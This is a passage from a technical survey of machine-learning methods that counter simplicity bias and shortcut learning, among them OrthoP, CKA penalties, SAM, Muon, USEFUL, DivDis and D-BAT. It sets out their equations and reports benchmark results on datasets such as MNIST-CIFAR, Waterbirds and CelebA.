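Color alone predicts the label correctly on about 85% of the training images, and shape on about 75%. The scores therefore suggest that the network used color in round 1, shape in round 2 and color again in round 3. The return to color is plausible because color matches the label on most of the images that a shape-based classifier gets wrong. Chen and colleagues propose stopping when accuracy on the retained images drops sharply, a rule that requires no test data.

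With invariant risk minimization on the frozen features, FeAT reached 70.6% accuracy on Colored MNIST, about the same as Bonsai's 70.3% and well above the 59.8% from plain features. When shape was the better predictor, FeAT reached 82.3% and Bonsai 76.7%.

Chen and colleagues also tested FeAT on six datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of realistic changes in data. With a plainly trained classifier, FeAT raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 55.5% to 68.1%. It also raised accuracy on Camelyon17 from 74.3% to 77.8%, but plain training varied by 6 points between runs. On the other four datasets, the score changed by less than 2 points. Even the gain on CivilComments may not reflect richer features, since retraining only the last layer on data without the spurious correlation gave 77.3% with either plain or FeAT features.

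### Removing the inputs that an earlier network used

Some methods restrict the next network directly, so they work even if the earlier network makes no mistakes. OrthoP restricts the next network's input. It builds on a finding by Morwani and colleagues that a network can depend almost entirely on a projection Px of its input onto a few directions. In the case they analyzed mathematically, P keeps only the one coordinate that linearly separates the classes. In experiments on photographs, P kept more than one direction, but far fewer than the input has.

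OrthoP first trains a network on the full inputs and finds P. It then trains a second network on

P⊥x = x − Px,

the part of each input that the first network mostly ignored, and combines the two networks' outputs. Morwani and colleagues found that the pair made more varied errors than two independently trained networks and was more robust to Gaussian noise in the inputs. One reason to expect this is that Gaussian noise is independent along orthogonal directions, so noise that misleads one network need not mislead the other. But noise is a gentler test than a shortcut that reverses, because it weakens every feature a little and makes none of them point to the wrong label.

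With OrthoP, as with orthogonal input gradients, the second network can still use the first one's feature. Suppose two pixels are both 1 for one class and both −1 for the other, and the first network gives them weights of 2 and 1. OrthoP removes the direction (2, 1), which leaves the direction (1, −2). Along that direction, the first class scores 1 − 2 = −1 and the second scores +1, so the second network can classify perfectly from the same two pixels. The projection would have removed the feature only if the first network had weighted the pixels equally.

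### Projecting off earlier weights

Yunis extends the projection to the weights of other layers and repeats it over many runs. The idea comes from an observation that training concentrates what a network has learned in a few directions of each weight matrix. The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as

W = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ,

where each v_i is a direction in the layer's input, u_i is the direction of the output it produces, and σ_i is the strength of the response. Yunis treats the directions with the largest σ_i as the network's most important features.

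1. Train a network normally until it converges.
2. For each weight matrix except the last, save the three input directions v_i with the largest singular values as columns of a matrix V.
3. Reset the weights and train again, replacing each gradient G with G(I − VVᵀ). Apply the same projection to the weights, because momentum could otherwise push them back toward the saved directions.
4. Add the new network's three leading directions to V and repeat.

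In the first layer, this has the same effect as removing the saved directions from the input, as OrthoP does. But it removes three new directions in every round, so a feature that remains after one round can be removed in a later one.

Yunis tested the method on MNIST-CIFAR with a four-layer fully connected network for up to 50 rounds. Every network fitted the training set almost perfectly. In the early rounds, the networks relied entirely on the digits, as a network does under standard training. In later rounds, replacing the photograph with one from the opposite class produced more than 60% error, while error with the digit replaced fell to about the same level as on unaltered images. So the networks had switched to the photographs, although the method had no information about which half of the image to avoid. Error on unaltered validation images also rose, because the photographs are harder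 to classify.

In the first round, the two strongest saved directions in the first layer looked like digits. In the middle rounds, the networks used finer and finer details of the digits, and they began using the photographs only after most of the useful digit information was gone. The method therefore finds complex features by using up the simple ones, which can take many rounds. The accuracy of linear probes for the photographs rose only from 65% in early networks to 69.3% in late ones, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so the swap test gives much stronger evidence of the switch to photographs.

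The matrix structure was essential. When Yunis flattened both the gradients and the saved components into long vectors before making them orthogonal, the networks learned almost nothing from the photographs. This is partly because each flattened vector removes far fewer dimensions. A 256 × 256 weight matrix has 65,536 entries, so making its gradient orthogonal to one flattened vector removes one of 65,536 dimensions. Projecting off one input direction removes 256 dimensions, because no unit in the layer can respond to that direction any longer. Networks trained with Muon, an optimizer that gives weaker directions larger updates, did not learn the photographs either.

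### Why the projection stopped helping on larger networks

Yunis then trained ResNet-18 networks on 64 × 64 pixel images from ten ImageNet classes and measured how well linear probes on the frozen networks classified CIFAR-100. The ensembles had ten members, and the single wide network had more parameters than all ten together.

| Networks | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1% |
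| Ten with different seeds | 29.8% |
| Ten with projected weights | 30.4% |
| Ten with a penalty on similar representations | 35.7% |

The projection added only 0.6 points to the result from different seeds. Yunis suspects that the new networks learned the same features in a different arrangement. Reordering a network's hidden units, and the next layer's weights to match, leaves the network's function unchanged. But it changes the next layer's leading input directions, so they can be nearly orthogonal to the saved ones. Only the first layer does not have this problem, because a network cannot rearrange its input pixels. In a convolutional network, the first layer processes only small patches, so constraining it probably does little to stop the network from recognizing whole objects.

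To check this, Yunis used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks represent the same batch of images. Let X and Y hold the two networks' representations, with one row per image and each column shifted to have a mean of zero. The matrix K = XXᵀ records how similar each pair of images is in the first network, and L = YYᵀ does the same for the second. Linear CKA is the cosine between these two matrices,

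CKA(X, Y) = Σ_ab K_ab L_ab / (‖K‖ ‖L‖).

CKA is 1 when both networks have the same pattern of similarities between images, and lower when they group the images differently. Rearranging a network's units does not change these similarities, so it does not lower the CKA. Yunis found about the same CKA between networks trained with projection as between networks trained with different seeds, so the projection had not made their representations more diverse.

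The next method penalizes CKA directly. The first network trains normally. For each batch in a later run, Yunis picks an earlier network j at random and adds

γ · (1/N) Σ_l CKA(X_l, Y_l)

to the new network's loss, where X_l and Y_l are the two networks' representations at layer l and N is the number of layers compared. This raised the CIFAR-100 accuracy to 35.7%, almost 6 points above different seeds. The standard deviations were at most 0.4 points, so chance does not explain the gain. Yunis did choose the layers and γ from many settings and reported the best, an advantage that a plain seed ensemble does not have.

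The training task was also unusually narrow. With only ten classes, a network can reach a low loss without learning most of the features that distinguish the 100 test classes, which leaves many for later networks to learn. The experiment does not show whether the penalty would help as much after training on all of ImageNet.

### Language models

Seed ensembles also work well for language models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studies training on a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. With 200 million tokens (short pieces of text), ensembles of independently trained models reached a lower loss than the limit that a well-regularized single model approached as it grew. The best recipe, which also used larger models and more passes through the text, was as good as the baseline would be with 5.17 times as much data. A single model one-eighth the size of the ensemble, trained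 to reproduce its outputs, kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. These losses are mostly in-distribution, where Zhang and Bottou's theory predicts no gain from joining runs. But that prediction assumes each run reaches the lowest possible loss, and models trained on so little text are probably far from it.

Yunis tested whether diversity methods generalize to a different kind of data better than training models with different random seeds. Yunis trained the models on BabiStories, a collection of simple stories, and measured the cross-entropy of their averaged predictions on Simple English Wikipedia (lower is better). An ensemble of six models with different seeds did better on Wikipedia than a single model three times as wide, but slightly worse on stories like those in the training data. None of the diversity methods clearly improved on the ensemble with different seeds.

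| Change to the training of later models | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| None, only different seeds | 7.68 |
| CKA penalty (five versions) | 7.69–7.72 |
| Reward for different predictions (three versions) | 7.66–7.69 |
| More weight on tokens an earlier model predicted badly (two versions) | 7.65–7.66 |
| More weight on tokens an earlier model was unsure of (two versions) | 7.65 |

The largest improvement is 0.03, and the two ensembles compared each have a standard deviation of about 0.02. Giving the models unequal weights in the average didn't help either. But better features would have been hard to detect in this setting, because the models predicted very little of the Wikipedia text. Their cross-entropy of 7.68 means they were about as uncertain as if choosing among 2,200 equally likely tokens.

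The CKA penalty made the models' representations less similar. To see whether this difference mattered for the task, Yunis also computed CKA between the gradients of the prediction loss at the same layers. These gradients measure how changing a representation would change the loss. In the image networks, the penalty changed the similarity of both the representations and the gradients. In the language models, the gradients stayed as similar as they were with different seeds. Yunis concludes that the models satisfied the penalty without changing their predictions much.

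One way to lower the CKA without changing the model's output is to add numbers to the representation that later layers ignore. If these numbers are large and vary randomly from one text to another, they dominate the similarity matrix K. Yunis tried to rule out some trivial solutions by averaging over the tokens in a text, comparing tokens individually, and projecting the representations onto random directions that changed during training, but none of these versions did better. Yunis suggests that predicting text takes up much more of a model's capacity than image classification does, which leaves less room to change the representation.

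The other methods in the table act on the predictions or the loss, so a model can't satisfy them by rearranging its hidden units. But rewarding different predictions can conflict with accuracy, as Ross and colleagues pointed out. Giving more weight to difficult tokens avoids this conflict, but some of those tokens may be impossible to predict. Yunis also suggests that difficult tokens already account for so much of the loss that giving them more weight barely changes the task. In this view, the methods lack a way to find parts of the training data that would lead a model to a different solution.

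## Changing the optimizer, the activation function or the data

Training several networks multiplies the computation, and each run still stalls once its fastest features have removed most of the error. Another approach is to make a single run learn its features at more similar speeds, so that it makes progress on the slow ones while there is still error to reduce. Researchers have tried this by changing the optimizer, the activation function, and how often each example appears in the training data.

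### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is an optimizer that computes each gradient at a slightly worse set of weights than the current one. For weights w, loss L and learning rate η, each step is

w̃ = w + ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖, then w ← w − η∇L(w̃).

The first formula moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The second takes the gradient at that point and applies it to the original weights. With ρ = 0, this is ordinary gradient descent. SAM was designed to find flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, because many researchers believed that such solutions do better on new data. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan, 2024) argues that SAM also has the separate effect of suppressing features that the network has already learned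 well, which gives the others a chance to develop.

Suppose that a network's last layer adds up an easy and a hard feature, so that the logit is v_eΦ_e + v_hΦ_h. For an example with label y, the gradient for the earlier layers is, up to its sign,

σ(−y(v_eΦ_e + v_hΦ_h)) · (v_e∇Φ_e + v_h∇Φ_h).

The first factor, the probability of the wrong label, sets how much the example counts. In the second factor, v_e and v_h act as learning rates for the two features. SAM's uphill step lowers both, but lowers v_e more because the easy feature has the larger output.

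For example, suppose the weights v_e and v_h are both 1, and the easy feature outputs 4 and the hard one 0.5 on a positive example. The first factor is then 0.011, so the example has almost no influence. An uphill step with ρ = 0.5 lowers v_e to 0.50 and v_h to 0.94. This raises the first factor sevenfold, to 0.077, and makes the hard feature's learning rate almost twice the easy one's. SAM restores some gradient on examples that the easy feature already fits, and directs more of it toward the hard feature.

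Springer and colleagues tested this on points with four coordinates. Two coordinates formed a linear feature, and the other two placed the classes on the arms of a spiral. Either pair was enough to classify every point. The network represented the two features separately, so the researchers could measure the accuracy of each directly. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), or gradient descent on small batches, fitted the labels perfectly but learned the spiral poorly. A simplified SAM that perturbs only the last layer also fitted the labels, and the spiral's error fell as ρ increased. Adding either the change in example weights or the change in feature learning rates to SGD reduced the spiral's error, and adding both did as well as the simplified SAM.

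The table gives the error, in percent, of linear probes trained on image data in which the two features were uncorrelated. The "easier" feature is whichever had the lower error after SGD.

| Dataset (easier / harder feature) | Easier, SGD | Easier, SAM | Harder, SGD | Harder, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair color / gender) | 10.9 | 8.7 | 20.9 | 15.1 |
| Waterbirds (bird / background) | 11.7 | 7.8 | 21.8 | 19.7 |
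| MNIST-CIFAR (digit / photograph) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| MNIST with clothing (digit / clothing) | 5.8 | 0.3 | 11.6 | 10.5 |

SAM improved or matched every probe, but on CelebA and Waterbirds the harder feature is the one that usually serves as the shortcut. The largest gain on CelebA was therefore in how well the network encoded gender. This helps a designer who later retrains the last layer on balanced data, but the probes don't measure whether the network's own predictions rely less on the shortcut. In a test of transfer to new image styles, a probe reached 90.8% accuracy on the sketches in PACS after SAM and 89.3% after SGD, but it was trained on labeled sketches.

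### Muon and the speed of learning

Muon is a recent optimizer that became popular because it trains language models quickly. It treats each layer's weights as a matrix. If the gradient for that matrix, averaged with those of recent steps, has the singular value decomposition G = USVᵀ, Muon's update is

W ← W − ηUVᵀ.

Dropping S sets every nonzero singular value to 1, so weak directions in the gradient get steps as large as strong ones. (In practice, Muon approximates this with a few matrix multiplications.)

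*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) describes the effect in a two-layer linear network. Let s be the strength of a feature in the data and a its current strength in the network. Under gradient descent from small weights, a grows at a rate of 2a(s − a), so learning the feature takes time proportional to 1/s. Under a simplified Muon without momentum, a grows at a rate proportional to √a until it reaches s, which takes time proportional to √s. If two features have strengths of 9 and 1, gradient descent takes nine times as long to learn the weak one as the strong one. The simplified Muon learns both at the same rate and finishes the weak one in a third of the time it takes to finish the strong one.

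Muon should help if the shortcut is the strong feature, and it did in several experiments where the shortcut was partially correlated with the label. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-34 on MNIST-CIFAR collages in which the digit matched the label 95% of the time and the photograph always did. Muon had higher worst-group accuracy than SGD throughout training. It also beat SGD on CelebA and MultiNLI. But Adam, the usual default optimizer, caught up with Muon on the collages and CelebA, and did slightly better on MultiNLI. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) also reports that Adam learns richer features than SGD and is more robust to spurious ones. Much of Muon's advantage may therefore reflect a weakness of SGD. The advantage may also be temporary, because in the linear model that Vasudeva and colleagues analyzed, gradient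 descent and the simplified Muon reach the same solution and differ only if training stops early.

When the digit and photograph in MNIST-CIFAR always agreed, the small fully connected networks that Yunis trained with Muon still did not use the photographs. Both the architecture and the data differed from those of Vasudeva and colleagues, who used collages in which the digit and photograph disagreed 5% of the time. Muon probably also failed because it equalizes the steps taken in different directions within one layer's gradient, whereas telling a car from a truck takes many units across several layers. Equal steps within a layer therefore do not make a complex feature as quick to learn as a simple one.

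Dragutinović and colleagues found that Muon can increase reliance on a shortcut. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST digits, adding to each a single pixel whose position gave away the label. When the pixel and the digit indicated different labels, the network mostly followed the digit if trained with SGD and the pixel if trained with Muon. Once the pixel was bright enough, Muon did better than SGD. They attribute this to SGD favoring the stronger feature, which is the digit when the pixel is faint and the pixel when it is bright, while Muon learns both together. They compared the optimizers at the point in training where each did best on images without the pixel, so someone without such images might not get the same result.

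Learning everything at once can also prevent a network from finding a rule that its tasks share. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small transformer to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. After training with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2, unseen in training, almost as well as in steps of 2. When trained with Muon instead, it learned the five training steps but did poorly on −2.

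How far Muon departs from SGD also depends on the batch size, according to Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*. In their linear model, Muon keeps only the sign of each feature's gradient, and small batches make that sign noisy. If the true gradient is g and the noise has standard deviation τ, the average update is

erf(g/(√2 τ)) ≈ √(2/π) · g/τ when g is much smaller than τ.

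With τ = 1, gradients of 0.1 and 0.3 give average updates of 0.08 and 0.24, whereas both updates would be 1 without noise. Noise therefore restores most of the difference in speed between weak and strong features. Jacobs and Burkholz found that smaller batches led to representations with fewer effective dimensions in vision transformers and language models, as this account predicts. However, Dragutinović and colleagues also trained on batches and still saw clear differences from SGD, so ordinary batch noise does not always cancel Muon's effect.

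### Learning the activation function

The bias toward simple functions also depends on the activation function, the nonlinear function a network applies to each hidden unit. The standard choice is ReLU, which outputs max(0, x). Earlier evidence suggests that even untrained ReLU networks tend to represent simple functions. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues built on this evidence and searched for activation functions that suit particular tasks better.

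Their method describes the activation function by its values at about 50 points, joined by straight lines, so the function can be smooth, jagged or periodic. An inner loop trains a network with the function held fixed. An outer loop then adjusts the function to reduce the loss on validation data, and the process repeats with new starting weights and a new split of the data. The restarts keep the function from fitting only one network, so it can be reused in later training runs. Teney and colleagues measured the complexity of a trained network by adding up how much its output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples.

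On four standard image classification datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, learned activation functions barely improved accuracy. When the search started from ReLU, it found a smooth version close to one already in wide use. But when networks predicted the class as a number instead of choosing among categories, learned functions clearly helped, and the better networks were more complex. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned functions closed the gap. But the best level of complexity varied across these datasets, and simple functions did best on some.

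The gains were largest on small algorithmic tasks such as modular addition, where the learned activation functions made training about ten times faster. A single function learned jointly on 22 such tasks averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. However, some networks with learned functions lost test accuracy as training continued, while ReLU networks that had found the general solution kept it.

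Teney and colleagues also used ten-class collages of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The ReLU network relied on the digits, as usual. They then learned one activation function for each half of the image, using validation collages in which only that half predicted the label. With nothing else changed, each function moved the network toward its half, even though the two halves were completely correlated in training. This is good evidence that the preference for digits does not come from gradient descent alone. Like the feature sieve, this remedy requires knowing in advance which feature is wanted, in this case to build the validation images. The network also went back to relying mainly on the simple features after enough training.

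### Repeating examples that networks learn late

Changing the data avoids SAM's extra computation. Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues (2024) propose the USEFUL method in *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization*.

1. Train a network briefly and cluster the examples by its outputs.
2. Find the cluster whose outputs are similar, which indicates examples with a simple feature that the network has already learned.
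3. Add one extra copy of every other example, and train on the enlarged dataset.

The extra copies increase the gradient from features that the network would otherwise learn late. Nguyen and colleagues designed the method to improve accuracy on the original data distribution, and it did so with both SGD and SAM on image datasets including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. When they combined it with variants of SAM and standard data augmentation, it gave the best results they knew of for several common networks, such as ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

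Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, extend the idea to language models, which take a lot of compute to train with SAM. When they fine-tuned Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), a version of SAM needed about six times the time and twice the memory of AdamW, a common form of Adam. They also proved that, early in the training of a simplified transformer, SAM divides learning time more evenly among features than gradient descent does. In their equations, SAM slows the learning of every feature, so its benefit comes from the balance between features, not from learning the complex ones faster.

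To find the late-learned examples with little compute, they used Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, as a proxy. They trained it for a third of one pass through MathInstruct, a set of 262,000 math problems with solutions, and recorded its loss on every example at five checkpoints. They clustered these loss curves into two groups, classified one group (about 38% of the examples) as hard, and upsampled it. They then fine-tuned Phi-2 and three smaller models (Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 0.6B) on the enlarged dataset and tested them on six sets of math problems.

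Accuracy improved for all four models with both AdamW and Muon. The largest relative gain was 18%, which would raise an accuracy of 30% to 35.4%. Weaker models tended to gain the most. Repeating the same number of randomly chosen examples made little difference, and repeating easy ones lowered accuracy, so the gain did not come from longer training. For Phi-2, the model's own loss curves worked about as well as those from the much smaller proxy.

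These controls show that the choice of examples matters, but not whether simplicity bias is the reason. A high loss can also mean that a problem needs more steps or covers a rarer topic, and training on such problems would improve math scores even if simplicity bias played no role. Most of the reported gains are in-distribution or close to it, since the image models were tested on new images from the same datasets and the language models on more math problems. These gains are not evidence that a model will stop using a shortcut when the data change.

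Group reweighting aims to raise worst-group accuracy and often concentrates on a very small share of the data. USEFUL and its extension aim instead for higher average accuracy, and they repeat a large share of the examples without identifying a shortcut. Both approaches depend on some examples lacking the easy feature. Every image in a completely correlated collage contains an informative digit, so a network would learn nearly all of them early in training. The few it learned late would mostly have badly written digits, and repeating them would train the network further on digits.

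## Training predictors to disagree on unlabeled data

Two networks can have different input gradients, weights or internal representations and still make the same predictions. Penalizing similar predictions avoids this problem, but Ross and colleagues pointed out that doing so on the training data conflicts with accuracy. Applying the penalty to unlabeled target data, which come from the changed source, can avoid the conflict. Suppose the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, and the unlabeled ones include cows on sand. An animal classifier and a background classifier agree on every training photograph but disagree about a cow on sand, so training can reward that disagreement without lowering training accuracy.

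Two methods based on this idea appeared at about the same time. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, which trains predictors to be statistically independent on the unlabeled data. Pagliardini and colleagues introduced D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), which trains predictors to disagree on as many unlabeled examples as possible.

### DivDis

DivDis trains one network whose shared layers feed several output heads, usually two. If ŷ_i is the answer of head i on the unlabeled data, the loss is

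Σ_i L(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(ŷ_i; ŷ_j) + λ₂ Σ_i KL(p(ŷ_i) ‖ p(y)).

The first term is each head's ordinary loss on the labeled training data. The second is the mutual information between two heads' answers,

I(ŷ_i; ŷ_j) = Σ_{a,b} p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p_i(a) p_j(b))],

where p(a, b) is how often head i answers a while head j answers b. It is zero when one head's answer does not help predict the other's. Lee and colleagues chose it over simple disagreement because a classifier and its exact opposite disagree about everything while using the same feature. The mutual information of such a pair is high, since either answer determines the other.

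Minimizing mutual information alone would allow a head to predict "cow" for every unlabeled photograph, because a constant prediction is independent of the other heads' predictions. The third term prevents this by pulling each head's overall distribution of predictions toward p(y), which is usually the label distribution in the training data. Without this term, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.5% on a version of Waterbirds in which label and background are completely correlated in the training data.

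Unlike the gradient-based methods, DivDis can train its shared layers along with the heads, because two heads that use different copies of the background would still give the same answers on the unlabeled photographs. Each training step takes about twice as much computation as usual, since it processes both a labeled and an unlabeled batch.

### D-BAT

D-BAT trains separate networks in sequence. The first trains normally. With two classes, the second adds to its ordinary training loss a penalty, weighted by α and summed over the unlabeled examples, of

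−log[p₁(1)p₂(0) + p₁(0)p₂(1)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities for each class. The bracket is the chance that the networks would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Suppose the first network gives class 1 a probability of 0.9. If the second gives it 0.1, the bracket is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and the penalty is 0.20. If the second also gives it 0.9, the bracket is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. When the first network is completely unsure, the penalty is 0.69 whatever the second predicts, so only examples on which the first network has a preference can steer the second. With more classes, D-BAT treats one network's predicted class as class 1 and groups all the others as class 0.

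Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training the networks together. This was less stable, and on a toy problem neither network learned the simplest solution, which may be the right one.

The motivation for the penalty is a worst-case argument. If some rule is correct on both the training data and the changed data, the first network's error on the changed data is its disagreement with that rule. Because the rule also fits the training data, this error cannot exceed the largest disagreement between the first network and any rule that fits the training data. The second network approximates the rule that disagrees most, so its disagreement with the first network indicates how wrong the first network could be. The argument does not establish that the second network is right.

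A theorem in the same paper covers two binary features, such as color and shape, that always match in training. If the first network uses color and the two features conflict in every unlabeled example, the D-BAT solution for the second network uses shape. The theorem does not cover cases where the features conflict in only some of the unlabeled examples.

### Why the unlabeled data matter

The same pair of heads can be ideal under one method's penalty and poor under the other's. Suppose one head recognizes the animal and the other recognizes the background, and cows and camels are equally common in the unlabeled photographs. The heads agree only when the background matches the animal as it did in training. If this happens in a share r of the photographs, the heads' mutual information is log 2 − H(r), where H(r) is the entropy of a binary variable that equals 1 with probability r. If every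 prediction has 90% confidence, the average D-BAT penalty is 1.71r + 0.20(1 − r).

| Share of matching photographs, r | Mutual information | D-BAT penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always conflict) | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 (independent) | 0 | 0.96 |
| 1 (always match) | 0.69 | 1.71 |

When animal and background are independent, all four combinations are equally common. The background head's answer then gives no information about the animal, so the mutual information is zero, as DivDis requires. But the heads agree on half the photographs, and D-BAT penalizes each agreement. Its penalty is lowest for a second network that reverses every background answer. That network would mislabel cows on grass, which raises the training loss, so the result depends on α, the weight of the penalty relative to that loss.

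When animal and background always conflict, the unlabeled photographs show only cows on sand and camels on grass. The two heads disagree about all of them, so the D-BAT penalty is as low as it can be at that confidence. But the heads' mutual information, which DivDis penalizes, is at its maximum, as it would be for two identical heads. The DivDis penalty would be lower for a second head that agrees with the background head half the time, which is possible if the second head mixes the two features.

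Pagliardini and colleagues criticized DivDis on these grounds, using a toy problem similar to one from Lee and colleagues. They took unlabeled points only from regions where the two features conflict, whereas the unlabeled points in the original problem covered all four feature combinations. Their criticism is correct when the features conflict on every unlabeled point, but it does not apply to the original experiment.

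The number of classes also matters. If ten classes are equally common and the background independently takes one of ten matching values, the features agree in only a tenth of the examples, so D-BAT can come close to its ideal conditions without a reversed correlation.

### Results under complete correlation

Lee and colleagues modified the Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI training sets by removing every example that contradicted the shortcut. They used the original validation sets, which still contain such examples, as unlabeled data, and chose between two heads using 16 labeled examples. One CelebA task was to predict whether a person's mouth was open, with lipstick as the shortcut. The other was to predict whether annotators had called a face attractive, with smiling as the shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

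| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA, open mouth | CelebA, attractive | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Plain training | 7.0 | 57.0 | 41.1 | 22.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 26.5 | 51.2 | 59.8 | 40.5 |
| Group DRO | 47.1 | 59.3 | 61.3 | 39.8 |
| DivDis | 82.4 | 85.6 | 68.5 | 71.5 |

The baselines were at a disadvantage because none used the unlabeled data, and Just Train Twice and Group DRO had no contradicting examples to reweight. In a fairer comparison on Waterbirds, an ordinary ensemble of two networks with the same selection step reached only 36.0%. The gain from DivDis therefore came mainly from its training rather than the choice of head. The Waterbirds validation set was also nearly ideal for mutual information, because half the birds of each kind appear on each background.

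On MNIST-CIFAR, DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy when the photograph determined the label, while plain training stayed at about 50%. On the four-block collages, the heads had unlabeled collages whose blocks varied independently, data that the gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues did not need. The best of four heads still reached only 53.4% on photographs, which is close to chance, compared with 99.4% on digits, 75.1% on house numbers and 66.1% on clothing.

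Lee and colleagues also tested a shortcut that occurs in hospitals. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the chest drain used to treat it, so a network can detect the drain instead of the disease. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.717 to 0.737, a much smaller gain than on the altered benchmarks. The researchers had balanced the unlabeled X-rays between patients with and without drains, which requires knowing the shortcut.

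Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT separately with unlabeled data from the same source as the test set and from a different source. For the digit-and-photograph collages, for example, the data from the different source showed frogs, cats and other objects but no cars or trucks. The table gives the accuracy in percent of the better of two networks, chosen on validation data. In the first three datasets, the shortcut correlated perfectly with the label in the training data but was random in the validation and test data.

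| Dataset | Plain training | D-BAT, unlabeled test source | Plain training | D-BAT, other unlabeled source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 12.3 | 90.2 | 27.1 | 90.1 |
| Digits with clothing | 52.9 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 89.0 |
| Digits with photographs | 50.0 | 73.3 | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| Waterbirds | 86.0 | 88.7 | – | – |
| Office-Home | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3 | 93.1 | 80.3 | 88.8 |

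(Plain training appears twice because changing the unlabeled source for the colored digits also meant training and testing on digits 0 to 4 only.)

D-BAT hardly changed the results on Office-Home, which contains 65 kinds of object in four styles and has no planted shortcut. Its large gain on Camelyon17's tissue images is more informative because it involves a real shift, with test images from a different hospital than the training images. DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy on Camelyon17, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabeled data.

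The drop from 73.3% to 58.0% on the collages may reflect a weakness that Pagliardini and colleagues describe. If a network can easily tell the unlabeled examples from the training examples, it can satisfy the penalty without learning a new feature, by still using the shortcut on the training data and changing its answers only on the unlabeled data. Large networks can do this more easily, and the best α ranged from 1 for some small networks to 0.000001 for a ResNet-50 on Camelyon17.

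### Sensitivity to the mix of unlabeled examples

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied r while keeping the training data fixed. To compare the penalties directly, they added a version of DivDis that trains its predictors in sequence, as D-BAT does. They used oracle selection, so any failure came from the training.

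One analysis starts with a two-dimensional problem in which the horizontal coordinate is the intended feature and the vertical coordinate is the shortcut. The first linear classifier uses the shortcut. When the two features always conflict in the unlabeled data, the second D-BAT classifier finds the intended feature, while the second DivDis classifier learns a diagonal boundary that mixes both. When the features are independent, the second DivDis classifier finds the intended feature. With a strong enough penalty, the second D-BAT classifier predicts the opposite of what the shortcut indicates and so misclassifies the training examples.

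Small image networks trained on MNIST-CIFAR followed the same pattern. D-BAT did best at r = 0 and DivDis at r = 0.5, and moving r away from the best value lowered accuracy by as much as 30 percentage points. Both methods fell to chance accuracy as r approached 1, because the unlabeled images then contained the same perfect correlation as the training set. Tuning the penalty strength separately for each r did not remove the effect.

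The differences were smaller on a version of CelebA in which hair color, the label, is completely correlated with gender, the shortcut. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6 | 82.8 | 74.6 |
| DivDis, trained in sequence | 84.8 | 86.1 | 73.2 |

Each method again performed best at its predicted value of r. But DivDis did as well as D-BAT even when the features always conflicted, which should favor D-BAT. On these faces, whether the unlabeled data broke the correlation at all mattered much more than whether they matched the penalty.

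Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating r and combining the penalties accordingly, or collecting unlabeled data with a suitable r. Both options require more than unlabeled images, because r depends on the true labels as well as the shortcut. If two predictors had already separated the features, their rate of agreement would give r, but the penalty is meant to produce that separation.

### Architecture and pretraining

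Benoit and colleagues then varied the network and how it was pretrained. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the completely correlated version of Waterbirds and average accuracy on Office-Home, in percent. All pretraining used ImageNet, and MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO are methods that pretrain without labels.

| Network | Waterbirds: plain | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: plain | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
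| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 | 25.2 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| ResNet-50, with labels | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 |
| Vision transformer, MAE | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 |
| Vision transformer, DINO | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 | 55.5 | 61.6 | 10.3 |
| Vision transformer, with labels | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 |

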